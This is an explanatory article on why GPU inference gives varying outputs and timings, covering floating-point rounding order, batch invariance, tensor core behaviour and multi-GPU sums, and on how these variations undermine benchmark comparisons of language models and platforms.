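# Non-determinism in GPU inference and fair benchmark comparisons across platforms

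## What runs on the GPU and what a fair comparison assumes

Non-determinism in GPU inference means that a trained neural network can give different outputs, or take different amounts of time, when it is run twice on a graphics processing unit (GPU) with the same input and settings. Inference means using a network after training, for example to label a photograph or answer a question. Researchers rank models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that produce a score or a running time. If two runs of the same model can differ by as much as the gap between two models, that gap is little evidence that one model is better.

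Outputs vary between runs mostly because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the arithmetic. Timings vary with the chip's state and load, so two runs can produce bit-identical outputs and still take different amounts of time.

### How a GPU splits up an operation

A GPU contains many small processors that work in parallel. The program it runs for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, is called a kernel, and a pass through a neural network is a long series of kernels. According to *Programming Model*, NVIDIA's guide for programmers, the GPU starts a kernel by creating a large number of threads, often millions, which all run the same code on different pieces of the data. The threads come in blocks, and each block runs on one of the GPU's multiprocessors. A GPU may have millions of blocks to run but only tens or hundreds of multiprocessors, so most blocks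 have to wait, and NVIDIA doesn't guarantee the order in which they run.

For many operations, the order doesn't matter. For example, a kernel that doubles a million numbers can double them in any order. The order does matter in a reduction, which combines many numbers into one, usually by adding them. Matrix multiplication consists largely of reductions, because each entry of the result is a sum of products. In a large model, that sum can have thousands of terms.

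A single thread could add those terms from first to last, but most of the chip would then sit idle. NVIDIA says that in its own library, each thread instead adds up a few numbers. Groups of 32 threads combine their partial sums, then the whole block combines the results of its groups, and a second kernel adds up the totals of all the blocks. With four numbers, the serial method computes ((a + b) + c) + d, and this tree of partial sums computes (a + b) + (c + d).

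GPUs also save time by processing several inputs together, as a batch. Fetching a model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory is slow, and one fetch can serve every input in the batch. Mathematically, each input's result is the same whether or not it is batched, but in practice the last bits may differ. *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the manual for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, warns that the first result of a batched multiplication may not match the result of the same multiplication done on its own.

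### Number formats and the order of addition

Computers keep a fixed number of digits, so the way a sum is grouped can change its result. A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two, with a sign, an exponent that sets the size, and a fraction that holds the digits. The leading digit of an ordinary number is always 1, so the hardware doesn't store it, and each format has one more significant bit than its fraction field. Three formats come up often in work on this subject.

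| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Significant bits | Every whole number exact up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 256 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 2,048 |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | 24 | 16,777,216 |

BF16 covers the same range of sizes as FP32 in half the space, but it stores fewer significant digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show the loss in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* with the number 1.00012, which FP32 stores as roughly 1.00012004 and both FP16 and BF16 store as 1.

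Now add 256, 1 and 1 in BF16. The sum 256 + 1 is 257, which in binary is 100000001. That has nine digits, and BF16 has room for eight. Between 256 and 512 the format can hold only even numbers, so 257 falls exactly halfway between two neighbours, 256 and 258. The usual rule for such ties, which NVIDIA's *Bfloat16 Arithmetic Functions* also follow, picks the neighbour whose last bit is 0. The fraction field of 256 is 0000000 and that of 258 is 0000001, so the answer is 256. Adding the second 1 runs into the same tie and gives 256 again. Starting from the other end, 1 + 1 is 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which BF16 can hold exactly:

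- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

The hardware is working correctly at every step here. An NVIDIA white paper on floating-point arithmetic gives an example in which adding the same three FP32 numbers in two different groupings produces results that differ in the last bits, although every step follows IEEE 754, the international standard for such arithmetic. Any CPU or GPU that follows the standard would produce the same two results.

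The BF16 example exaggerates the effect in a real matrix multiplication. According to PyTorch, kernels that multiply 16-bit numbers typically keep the running total in FP32, though by default the library lets some GPUs round intermediate totals to BF16. With an FP32 total, changing the order of the additions usually alters only the last digits. But when the kernel rounds that total to BF16 for the next operation, even a tiny difference can change which BF16 value it rounds to, so the next operation starts from a different number.

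### How a language model produces text

A large language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how this runs in two phases in vLLM, a popular serving engine (software that schedules and runs requests to a model). In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and saves some intermediate results for each, called keys and values, in the key-value cache. In decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time, processing only the newest token at each step and reading the earlier results from the cache instead of recomputing them.

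The engine can draw the next token at random according to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero. Greedy decoding involves no chance, but it can still produce different texts when the two leading tokens are so close that a rounding difference swaps them. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) recorded such a swap in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. At the 280th decoding step, a logit of 24.625 became 24.5, two tokens changed places, and the texts diverged from there. That change of 0.125 is the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers of that size.

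One swapped token can change the rest of an answer because every later token depends on it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests to a Llama model first one at a time and then in shifting batches. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

The batches shift because a busy engine can add new requests and remove finished ones after each step, a practice known as dynamic or continuous batching. The number of other requests in a batch therefore depends on who else is using the server at that moment.

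### Three properties behind the word "deterministic"

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an apparent contradiction. All the kernels in a language model's forward pass (one run through the network) are deterministic, and the server's forward pass as a whole can also be called deterministic, yet its users get varying results. Separating the different properties that "deterministic" can refer to resolves the contradiction.

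Run-to-run determinism means that the same program gives the same bits every time it runs on the same device with the same input. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices a thousand times and found no difference from the first product. So a sum computed in parallel stays the same from run to run if the kernel fixes the order in which it combines partial sums.

It is unclear whether every kernel in a language model passes such a test. Thinking Machines Lab and Gond and colleagues suggest that they all do, but Qi and colleagues found an exception on NVIDIA's H100. With one prompt at a time, greedy decoding and the default attention kernel (attention relates each token to earlier ones), four runs of the same set-up produced two different texts. The swap at step 280 came from this investigation. When the researchers turned off the default kernel, repeated runs agreed to the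 last bit. A tester therefore can't assume run-to-run determinism, even on a single machine with no other users.

Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests the GPU processes with it. A kernel can give the same bits on every run at a batch size of 8, and on every run at 32, but different bits at 8 than at 32, because many kernels add in a different order when the shape of the data changes. The server's arithmetic repeats if the whole batch repeats, but a user controls only one request in the batch, so sending the same request twice can give different results.

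The effect can be large. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a test in which eight simultaneous senders sent 70 prompts to one server running Gemma 4 31B. The output varied on 58 prompts with vLLM's batch-invariant mode off and on none with it on, all else equal. The mode is off by default, and vLLM's manual page *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature.

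Cross-device reproducibility means that different types of GPU give the same result for the same input. NVIDIA's reduction library guarantees run-to-run determinism by default and offers agreement between GPUs as a separate, stricter setting. Moving a computation between a GPU and a CPU, or updating the software, can also change the bits of the result. Reproducibility only requires results to match, so a wrong answer can still be reproducible.

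### Latency, throughput and wall-clock time

Latency is how long one request takes. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a work-in-progress draft, defines end-to-end latency as the time from sending a request to receiving the complete response, and time to first token as the wait before any of the answer appears. Throughput is how much work the system finishes per second, in tokens, requests or images. Wall-clock time is the total time elapsed from the start to the end of a computation, including waiting, whereas processor time adds up only the periods when each processor core was busy.

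There is a tradeoff between latency and throughput, which Gordic explains in terms of batch size. While the batch is small, the GPU spends most of a decoding step reading weights from memory, so computing ten tokens can take about as long as computing one. Past a certain size, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and each step slows down, so every user waits longer for the next token even though the server may produce more tokens in total. A claim of "twice as fast" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the batch size and whether it refers to latency or throughput. The steps being timed also matter. Gaikwad warns against directly comparing a bare engine's timings with those of a full service, which also include steps such as authentication and safety filtering.

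### What three kinds of comparison take for granted

The most familiar kind of comparison is between two neural models. Two language models answer the same questions, and the one with more right answers ranks higher. This assumes that the score depends on the model and not on the platform, meaning the processors, drivers, libraries, serving engine and settings used to run it. The outputs need not match bit for bit, as long as the score changes by less than the gap between the models. On a test of 100 questions, one changed grade moves the score by a full percentage point. Yuan and colleagues note that many researchers report a single run to save computing costs, and a single run doesn't show how much the score varies.

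A comparison of accuracy alone doesn't require timings. A claim about speed assumes that both models ran on the same platform under the same load, and that repeated timings differ by less than the claimed advantage. With language models, variation in output can also cause variation in timing, because a different token can lead to a longer answer, which takes more time to generate.

A fair comparison between a neural method and a conventional baseline, such as a numerical solver for fluid flow, a hand-written routing heuristic or a standard image codec, depends mostly on timing. Researchers usually judge the outputs by an error measure or an objective value, so a difference in the last bit seldom changes the conclusion. Compression is an exception because the receiver may have to reproduce the sender's numbers exactly. Conventional code can also produce small numerical differences. NVIDIA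 gives the example of a common CPU library that returned different values for the cosine of 5,992,555 depending on whether the compiler used 32-bit or 64-bit mode.

The main result in this kind of work is often a speed-up, which is the baseline's wall-clock time divided by the network's. Using this ratio as a comparison assumes that both times are repeatable and that the two machines are a reasonable match, although the network typically runs on a GPU and the baseline often runs on a CPU. Variation in either time also changes the ratio. If a solver takes between 90 and 110 seconds and a network takes between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, the speed-up could be anything from 75 to about 138.

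The remaining kind of comparison runs the same model on two platforms to find out which platform is better. The result is the timing, and the output is used to check that both platforms did the same job. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for the industry. It required each platform to reach 98 or 99 percent of the score that a reference version of the model achieves in FP32. It did not require identical outputs, because that would have ruled out many legitimate optimisations. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with a reference accuracy of 76.456 percent, the threshold is about 75.7 percent, and two platforms can both meet it while disagreeing about many individual photographs.

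MLPerf sets a minimum accuracy because a platform can gain speed by degrading the model, sometimes accidentally. Reddi and colleagues cite an object detector whose score fell from 23.1 to 22.3 percent when engineers converted it from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, a version for mobile devices that carries out one step differently. The detector lost about 3.5 percent of its original score, while MLPerf allows object detectors to lose at most 1 percent.

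MLPerf defines the scenarios in which systems are timed. One scenario sends queries one after another and records the latency that 90 percent of them stay within. Another, the offline scenario, sends at least 24,576 samples at once and records throughput. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* from MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, allow comparisons only between results from the same benchmark and scenario, in compatible versions. The choice of scenario can change the margin between two chips. In AMD's figures for the language model GPT-OSS-120B, reported in The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, AMD's MI355X beat NVIDIA's B200 by 11 percent in the offline scenario and by 15 percent in the server scenario, where requests arrive at random times. It reached 91 percent of the performance of NVIDIA's newer B300 in the offline scenario and 82 percent in the server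 scenario. Ranking the chips by these margins assumes that repeating the timings would change them by only a few points.

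## Tests of single operations: why the same calculation gives different bits

A computer that always adds the same numbers in the same order, at the same precision, makes the same rounding errors every time. So when the same calculation gives different bits, the order or the precision has changed. Tests of single operations have found several causes, only some of which can occur when the same program runs again on the same machine.

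| Cause | What determines the result | Can an exact repeat on one machine differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Which thread finishes first | Yes |
| Splitting a long sum into parts | The shape of the input, including batch size | No |
| Choosing a kernel by rule | Shape, device and library version | No |
| Choosing a kernel by timing it (autotuning) | Small variations in speed | Yes, after a restart |
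| Rounding inside tensor cores | GPU generation | No |
| The TF32 format | GPU generation and settings | No |
| Adding across several GPUs | Number of GPUs and communication method | On some older software |

### Atomic additions

The simplest way for thousands of threads to compute one total is for each thread to add its own number to the same place in memory. Atomic addition makes this safe by letting only one thread add at a time, so no number gets lost. But the order in which the threads add their numbers isn't fixed, and it can differ on every run.

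Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, measured how the order of addition affects a sum. When they shuffled a million random 64-bit numbers and added them again, the total changed by about 4 × 10⁻¹³ in one trial and 2 × 10⁻¹³ in another. These differences are negligible for most purposes, but CP2K, a quantum-mechanical simulation program, has correctness tests with tolerances as low as 10⁻¹⁴.

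They also timed several ways of computing 100 sums of about 4.2 million numbers each. Adding every number atomically took 872 milliseconds on NVIDIA's V100, because additions to one place in memory happen one at a time. The other methods took between 6.5 and 6.9 milliseconds. The fastest of these used atomic additions only to combine the subtotals of the blocks, and it was 0.2 percent faster than the best deterministic method. On the newer GH200 it was 4.5 percent faster, and on AMD's MI250X a deterministic method was fastest. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to use atomic additions for a plain sum. NVIDIA's own reduction library uses atomic additions only if the programmer gives up the guarantee of determinism.

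### Splitting a long sum into parts

A typical matrix multiplication kernel cuts the result into tiles and gives each tile to one multiprocessor, which computes each sum in that tile from start to end. This can leave much of the chip idle. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 1,024 by 1,024 result cut into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, too few to fill a large GPU. The kernel can then split each sum, so that one multiprocessor adds the first half of the terms, another adds the second half, and a final step adds the two results. Programmers call this split-K, because K is the usual name for the number of terms in each sum.

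Split-K involves no race if the kernel combines the parts in a fixed order. But the number of parts depends on the shape of the matrices, which includes the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplied just the first row by the same second matrix. The two results for the first row should be identical, but they differed by as much as 1,669.25. The example is extreme because the entries run from −1,000 to 1,000. Their products can be as large as a million and mostly cancel when added, but the rounding errors remain. Running the script again gives the same discrepancy.

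Attention kernels split sums too. To produce one token, the kernel reads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. It might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 to keep the chip busy, but it needs fewer parts when the batch contains more requests.

The same prompt can also give different bits depending on whether its opening tokens are already in the cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached tokens separately from new ones. A prompt of 128 new tokens fills four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already cached from an earlier request, they take three blocks and the remaining 48 take two. The kernel then uses five blocks and adds the numbers in a different order.

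### Kernels chosen by rule or by stopwatch

A GPU library contains many kernels for the same operation and picks one based on the data's shape and the device. With a batch size of 1, the fastest kernels for matrix multiplication usually don't use the GPU's dedicated matrix circuits. PyTorch's attention function chooses among four implementations at runtime. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), each adds in a different order, so their results may not match bit for bit.

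Autotuning makes the choice of algorithm less predictable. When a program calls NVIDIA's convolution library, cuDNN, with data of a new size, an optional feature times several algorithms and uses the fastest until the program ends. If two algorithms have similar speeds, measurement noise can change which one is selected, and PyTorch's documentation warns that the choice can differ between runs on the same machine. The output can then differ too.

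Available memory can also affect which method a library uses. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS* (2026), the manual for the company's matrix library, describes a mode that imitates 64-bit arithmetic using 8-bit integers. This mode needs up to 8 GB of working memory. If that memory isn't available, the library uses ordinary 64-bit arithmetic for that call, so NVIDIA tells programmers who need reproducible results to reserve the memory beforehand. An environment variable can also make the library imitate FP32 multiplication with nine BF16 multiplications, without any change to the program's code.

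Even a single dot product can vary between devices. In *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, a user called Icey reports running the same compiled program with the same inputs on two machines. The results differed by 2⁻¹⁶ (0.0000152587890625) or twice that, as one would expect if only the last bits had changed.

Another forum thread, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, quotes an older version of the cuBLAS documentation, in which NVIDIA promises the same bits on every run only with the same software version, GPU architecture and number of multiprocessors. For one set of matrix routines, NVIDIA also warns that the bits may change with the number of threads or the spacing of the data in memory.

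### Rounding inside tensor cores

Since the V100 of 2017, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had tensor cores, circuits dedicated to multiplying small matrices. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) explains that these circuits don't follow IEEE 754 because rounding after every addition would make them more expensive. A tensor core instead aligns several products with the largest one, drops the lowest bits that no longer fit, adds the products and rounds once at the end. With FP16 inputs, the V100 adds four products at a time and the A100 adds eight. *Hawkeye* (2026) finds that Hopper, the generation after the A100's Ampere, adds sixteen and keeps 25 bits during the addition, while Ampere keeps 24.

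In decimal, for example, a machine that lines up the numbers and keeps only three digits computes 100 + 0.6 + 0.6 as 100, because it drops the digits after the decimal point. A machine that keeps four digits while adding gets 101.2, which it stores in three digits as 101. The extra digit changes the result even though both machines take the same inputs and store the result in the same format.

NVIDIA documents little of this, so researchers work it out from test inputs, and they don't always agree. In *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) studied three generations of tensor cores, up to Ampere, and concluded that, contrary to earlier reports, they do not round toward zero when they accumulate. *Hawkeye*, a year later, finds that tensor cores on Ampere and Hopper do round toward zero. The method of Khattak and Mikaitis looks more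 reliable than hand-made tests, which only detect behaviour somebody thought to look for. For each of eleven GPUs, they built a software model of the tensor core, compared it with the real chip on ten million random inputs, and revised the model until every bit matched.

Whichever account of the rounding is right, fixing the order of additions in a kernel can't guarantee that a V100 and an H100 give the same result when both use their tensor cores, because the difference arises inside a single hardware instruction.

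### The TF32 format

TF32 is a 19-bit format with the range of FP32 but only 10 fraction bits. Its use is easy to miss because the inputs and outputs are still FP32, but the tensor cores use only the first 10 fraction bits of each input. Near 1, adjacent TF32 values are about 0.001 apart, compared with about 0.0000001 for FP32. According to PyTorch, even multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should leave it unchanged, can change it.

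On NVIDIA GPUs from Ampere onward, PyTorch turns TF32 off for matrix multiplications but on for convolutions. An image classifier described as an FP32 model may therefore do most of its arithmetic in TF32 on an A100 but in FP32 on a V100, which predates TF32. AMD's MI300 also has a TF32 mode, but it rounds running totals down. According to PyTorch, this gives its results a small negative bias, and the corresponding error on NVIDIA's chips is a third to a half as large.

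### Adding across several GPUs

When a model is too big or too slow for one GPU, engineers often divide each matrix multiplication among several. Each GPU then holds part of every sum, and an operation called all-reduce adds the parts and sends the total to every GPU. Going from two GPUs to four changes how the sum is grouped, even if nothing else changes.

The method of communication between GPUs can also change the result. In a ring, the software cuts the data into chunks, and each chunk travels from GPU to GPU, with each GPU adding its contribution. Different chunks start at different GPUs, so the order of addition for a number depends on which chunk contains it. With only two GPUs this makes no difference, since a + b equals b + a even in floating point. Gond and colleagues list ring-based all-reduce as sensitive to both the batch size and a request's position in the batch, and tree-based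 all-reduce, with particular settings, as sensitive to neither. The results of NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication depend on the batch size but not on the position.

Some systems do the addition inside the network switch. Thinking Machines Lab notes that these sums are deterministic on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and on Hopper chips with CUDA 12.8 or later.

### Thread races or batch size?

Thinking Machines Lab argues that many explanations of why language models vary at temperature zero miss the main cause. These explanations mention only the race, in which threads finish in an unpredictable order and change the result because floating-point addition depends on order. The lab calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis. Yuan and colleagues give a version of it when they write that thread scheduling determines the order of a reduction.

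Its argument starts from the repeated matrix multiplication, which gave the same bits a thousand times on a GPU full of concurrent threads. Races between those threads should have changed the bits if they were the problem, but the kernel adds in a fixed order. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the forward pass of a language model normally contains no atomic additions, and Gond and colleagues agree. Consistent with this, PyTorch's documentation lists the forward pass of all four attention implementations as deterministic. It lists the backward pass, which only training needs, as non-deterministic by default in three of them.

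The load on a busy server varies, which changes the batch size. The batch size affects which kernels run and how they split the work, and these determine the order in which numbers are added. The same would happen on a server without GPUs if its kernels also depended on batch size.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the idea by prompting Qwen3-235B 1,000 times with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

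This is strong evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter alone. The new kernels replaced all the old ones, so the experiment would also have removed any race in the old ones. The repeated multiplication rules out a race for that kernel and shape, but not for every kernel in every engine. Thinking Machines Lab says only that most common matrix multiplication kernels give exactly the same results each time. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Why is torch.mm non deterministic?*, a user turned on PyTorch's determinism setting and got an error from an ordinary linear layer because cuBLAS needed another setting to give deterministic results. Qi and colleagues found that the default attention kernel on the H100 gave two different texts in four identical runs.

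Batch size explains most of the variation on a shared server, though races between threads remain possible in particular kernels. Yuan and colleagues changed the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size. Each of these changes the planned order of addition, so races aren't needed to explain their measurements.

### Where races still matter

The race explanation works well for operations that scatter numbers to positions listed in the data. PyTorch's `index_add` adds each row of one array to a row of another, using a list of destination row numbers. If several rows have the same destination, several threads may try to add to it at once.

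A plain sum doesn't need atomic additions, because the programmer knows in advance which numbers belong together and can plan the order. With `index_add`, a list of indices determines which numbers belong together, and the kernel only receives that list when it runs, so planning an order takes much longer. Shanmugavelu and colleagues timed `index_add` on an array of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers on an H100. It took 12.8 microseconds with atomic additions and 161 microseconds in the deterministic version, more than twelve times as long.

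Graph neural networks rely on such operations because each node updates its description by combining the descriptions of its neighbours. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained one such network, GraphSAGE, to sort the scientific papers in the Cora dataset into seven subjects. Cora contains 2,708 papers connected by 5,429 citation links. The researchers removed every source of randomness except `index_add` and trained 1,000 models for ten passes through the data. All 1,000 ended with different weights, although their losses (the measure of error that training reduces) were similar.

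They then separated training from inference by using the deterministic version of `index_add` in one, both or neither.

| Training | Inference | Average relative difference in outputs | Share of output values that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic | Non-deterministic | 2.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 12% |
| Non-deterministic | Deterministic | 4.27 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| Non-deterministic | Non-deterministic | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% |

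The second row is the clearest case of a race in inference, because the outputs differ even though the weights and input are the same. The shares in the last column are only rough, since their standard deviations are larger than the shares themselves. The outputs differ by a few parts per million, which would seldom change the subject that gets the highest score out of seven. Such differences matter more in molecular simulation, where graph networks are also popular and tolerances are tighter.

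Determinism slowed inference on the H100 from 2.17 to 3.92 milliseconds. Shanmugavelu and colleagues also ran the model on a Groq chip, which prevents races by fixing the timing of every step before the program starts. Inference there took 0.066 milliseconds, about 33 times faster than the non-deterministic GPU version. This shows that determinism need not be slow on hardware designed for it. The ratio is weak evidence about larger models, though, because one small graph probably leaves most of an H100 idle and two of the six researchers worked for a Groq subsidiary.

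### What determinism flags guarantee

Many researchers turn on PyTorch's `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` setting in the hope of getting reproducible results. It replaces non-deterministic algorithms with deterministic ones where PyTorch has them, and otherwise stops the program with an error, which helps the tester find the operation causing the problem.

PyTorch's `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms` guarantees only run-to-run determinism on the same software and hardware. According to the documentation, the setting is "not always enough" to make an application reproducible. Some operations also need `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG`, the cuBLAS environment variable from the forum thread, and the user must turn off convolution autotuning separately.

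The flag also doesn't make kernels batch-invariant, because a different batch counts as a different input. So a researcher can turn on every flag, get no errors, and still see a model's answers change when the batch size changes.

The guarantee doesn't cover different types of GPU either. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, random seed and determinism flags, and the results still diverged. They note that models trained on different GPU types can have similar overall accuracy but give very different predictions. These results show the limit of the flags, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect in inference, because small errors have far more steps in which to build up during training.

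PyTorch's lists of affected operations aren't fully reliable. Shanmugavelu and colleagues got an error when they asked for a deterministic version of `scatter_reduce`, and concluded that the documentation might be wrong or incomplete. One page of the current documentation lists `index_add` among the operations that PyTorch's determinism flag makes deterministic, but the example on another page shows it raising an error because it has no deterministic version. The safest check is to run the operation many times and compare the outputs bit by bit.

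### How one bit becomes a different text

Most differences in the last bit disappear when the next step rounds to a shorter format, but a few grow. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in FP32 in two different orders gives results about 0.000002 apart, which is one step in that format. These results happen to be so close to the halfway point between two FP16 numbers that one rounds up to 23.390625 and the other down to 23.375, making the difference 8,192 times larger. By the same ratio, a difference of one FP32 step should cross such a point about once in 8,192 values, and a layer of a large language model computes thousands of values for every token.

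The differences pass from layer to layer until they reach the logits. They usually don't change which token ranks first, because the leading token is far enough ahead. They can change it when the top two tokens are nearly tied, as in the swap that Qi and colleagues recorded.

Yuan and colleagues show another near tie, where two BF16 runs diverged after producing identical text. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so the model wrote "know". In the other, "have" got 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so it wrote "have".

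A drop of three percentage points looks too big for a rounding error, but it isn't. A model turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the total, so the gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

ln(49.75 / 43.91) ≈ 0.125

This is again one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, so "know" had the smallest lead the format allows at that size.

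Comparison with the third token in the list, "need", shows which logit moved. Its probability was 3.18 percent in the first run and 3.39 percent in the second. The logit gap between "have" and "need" was about 2.625 both times, while the gap between "know" and "need" fell from 2.75 to 2.625. So "know" dropped by one BF16 step relative to the other two, and the model wrote a different word.

To see how the risk of a swap grows with length, let p be the chance that one occurs at any one token while the texts still match. The chance of getting through T tokens without a swap is (1 − p)^T, so the chance that the texts diverge is

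1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 1/5,000, which is only an illustration, the formula gives:

| Tokens (T) | Chance that the texts diverge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 2,048 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 32,768 | 99.9% |

The values 2,048 and 32,768 are the limits Yuan and colleagues set for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. An image classifier makes one choice per image, so the first row applies to it. A reasoning model may be close to the last row, and Yuan and colleagues found that its two most likely tokens often have very similar probabilities, which also raises p.

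The formula assumes that every token carries the same risk of a swap, but in real texts the risk varies. In the Feynman experiment, no answers diverged in the first 102 tokens, and then 8 of the 1,000 diverged at the next token. The average risk in that experiment was also much higher than 1 in 5,000. The most common text appeared only 78 times in 1,000, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8 percent of the time. Over 1,000 tokens, that corresponds to a p of at least 1 in 400.

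The number format changes p because it changes the size of the errors but leaves the near ties roughly unchanged. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 7 billion weights on 500 mathematics problems in 12 different set-ups. In BF16, the model produced at least two different texts for more than 90 percent of the problems. In FP32, it did so for 2.2 percent, and those texts usually diverged much later.

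Random sampling with a fixed seed can still produce different outputs. The seed fixes the random numbers, but rounding slightly shifts the token probabilities they are used to choose from. If a random number falls close to the boundary between two tokens, that shift can change which token is chosen.

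## Experiments that change the GPU, the number of GPUs or the batch size

A different token changes a benchmark score only if it changes the grade an answer receives. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can use different words and reach the same answer, so a model's text can vary widely while its score barely changes. To measure how much scores change, researchers run whole benchmarks repeatedly with the same model and change only the platform.

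Earlier research on this kind of noise looked at training. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen showed in 2021 that changing one bit of a network's starting weights can produce a very different trained network, and Zhuang and colleagues studied how training tools add randomness. These results don't carry over to inference, where the weights stay fixed and an error can only spread within one answer.

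### Twelve platforms and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: two reasoning models from DeepSeek and two ordinary models from the Qwen and Llama families. The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 problems from an American math competition), MATH500 (500 math problems), and the easy, medium and hard sets of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

The researchers ran each model on each benchmark with greedy decoding on 12 platforms, one for each combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They did this in BF16, FP16 and FP32, and calculated the standard deviation of each set of 12 scores. The table gives the standard deviations for the two mathematics benchmarks, in percentage points.

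| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (ordinary) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

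The worst case is larger than Yuan and colleagues' summary, "up to 9% variation in accuracy", suggests, because the 9% is a standard deviation of 9.15 points. For twelve scores to have a standard deviation that large, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart. Each AIME'24 problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best and worst platforms differed by at least six problems out of 30.

FP32 removed the spread on AIME'24 for all four models and nearly removed it on MATH500. FP16 usually reduced the spread. The scores of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the six A100 platforms, converted here to numbers of correct answers, illustrate the standard deviations.

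| A100 GPUs | Batch size | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 14 | 13 | 435 | 434 |
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 431 | 434 |
| 2 | 32 | 11 | 13 | 429 | 434 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 13 | 427 | 434 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 13 | 443 | 433 |
| 4 | 32 | 14 | 13 | 435 | 435 |

In BF16, the AIME'24 result moved by 5 problems, or 16.7 percentage points, while the MATH500 result moved by 16 problems, or only 3.2 points. Random noise in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so MATH500 should be about four times steadier than AIME'24. Across all 12 platforms it was nearly nine times steadier, probably because the model solves about 87 percent of MATH500, which leaves fewer problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes misses.

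On LiveCodeBench, the standard deviations ranged from 0.40 to 2.31 points in BF16 and stayed below 0.8 in FP32. Yuan and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the standard deviation grows with difficulty. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it was 1.67 points on the easy set, 2.28 on the medium set and 1.19 on the hard set. However, the model solves only about 6 percent of the hard problems, so 1.19 points is a large share of its score.

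Answer length varied even more. For each AIME'24 problem, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of answer length across the 12 platforms. In BF16, it averaged about 9,200 tokens for one reasoning model and 9,300 for the other, with answers capped at 32,768 tokens. The two non-reasoning models averaged 211 and 119 tokens. In FP32, all four figures fell to zero. Researchers trying to shorten a model's reasoning could therefore credit their method with a reduction that came from a change of platform.

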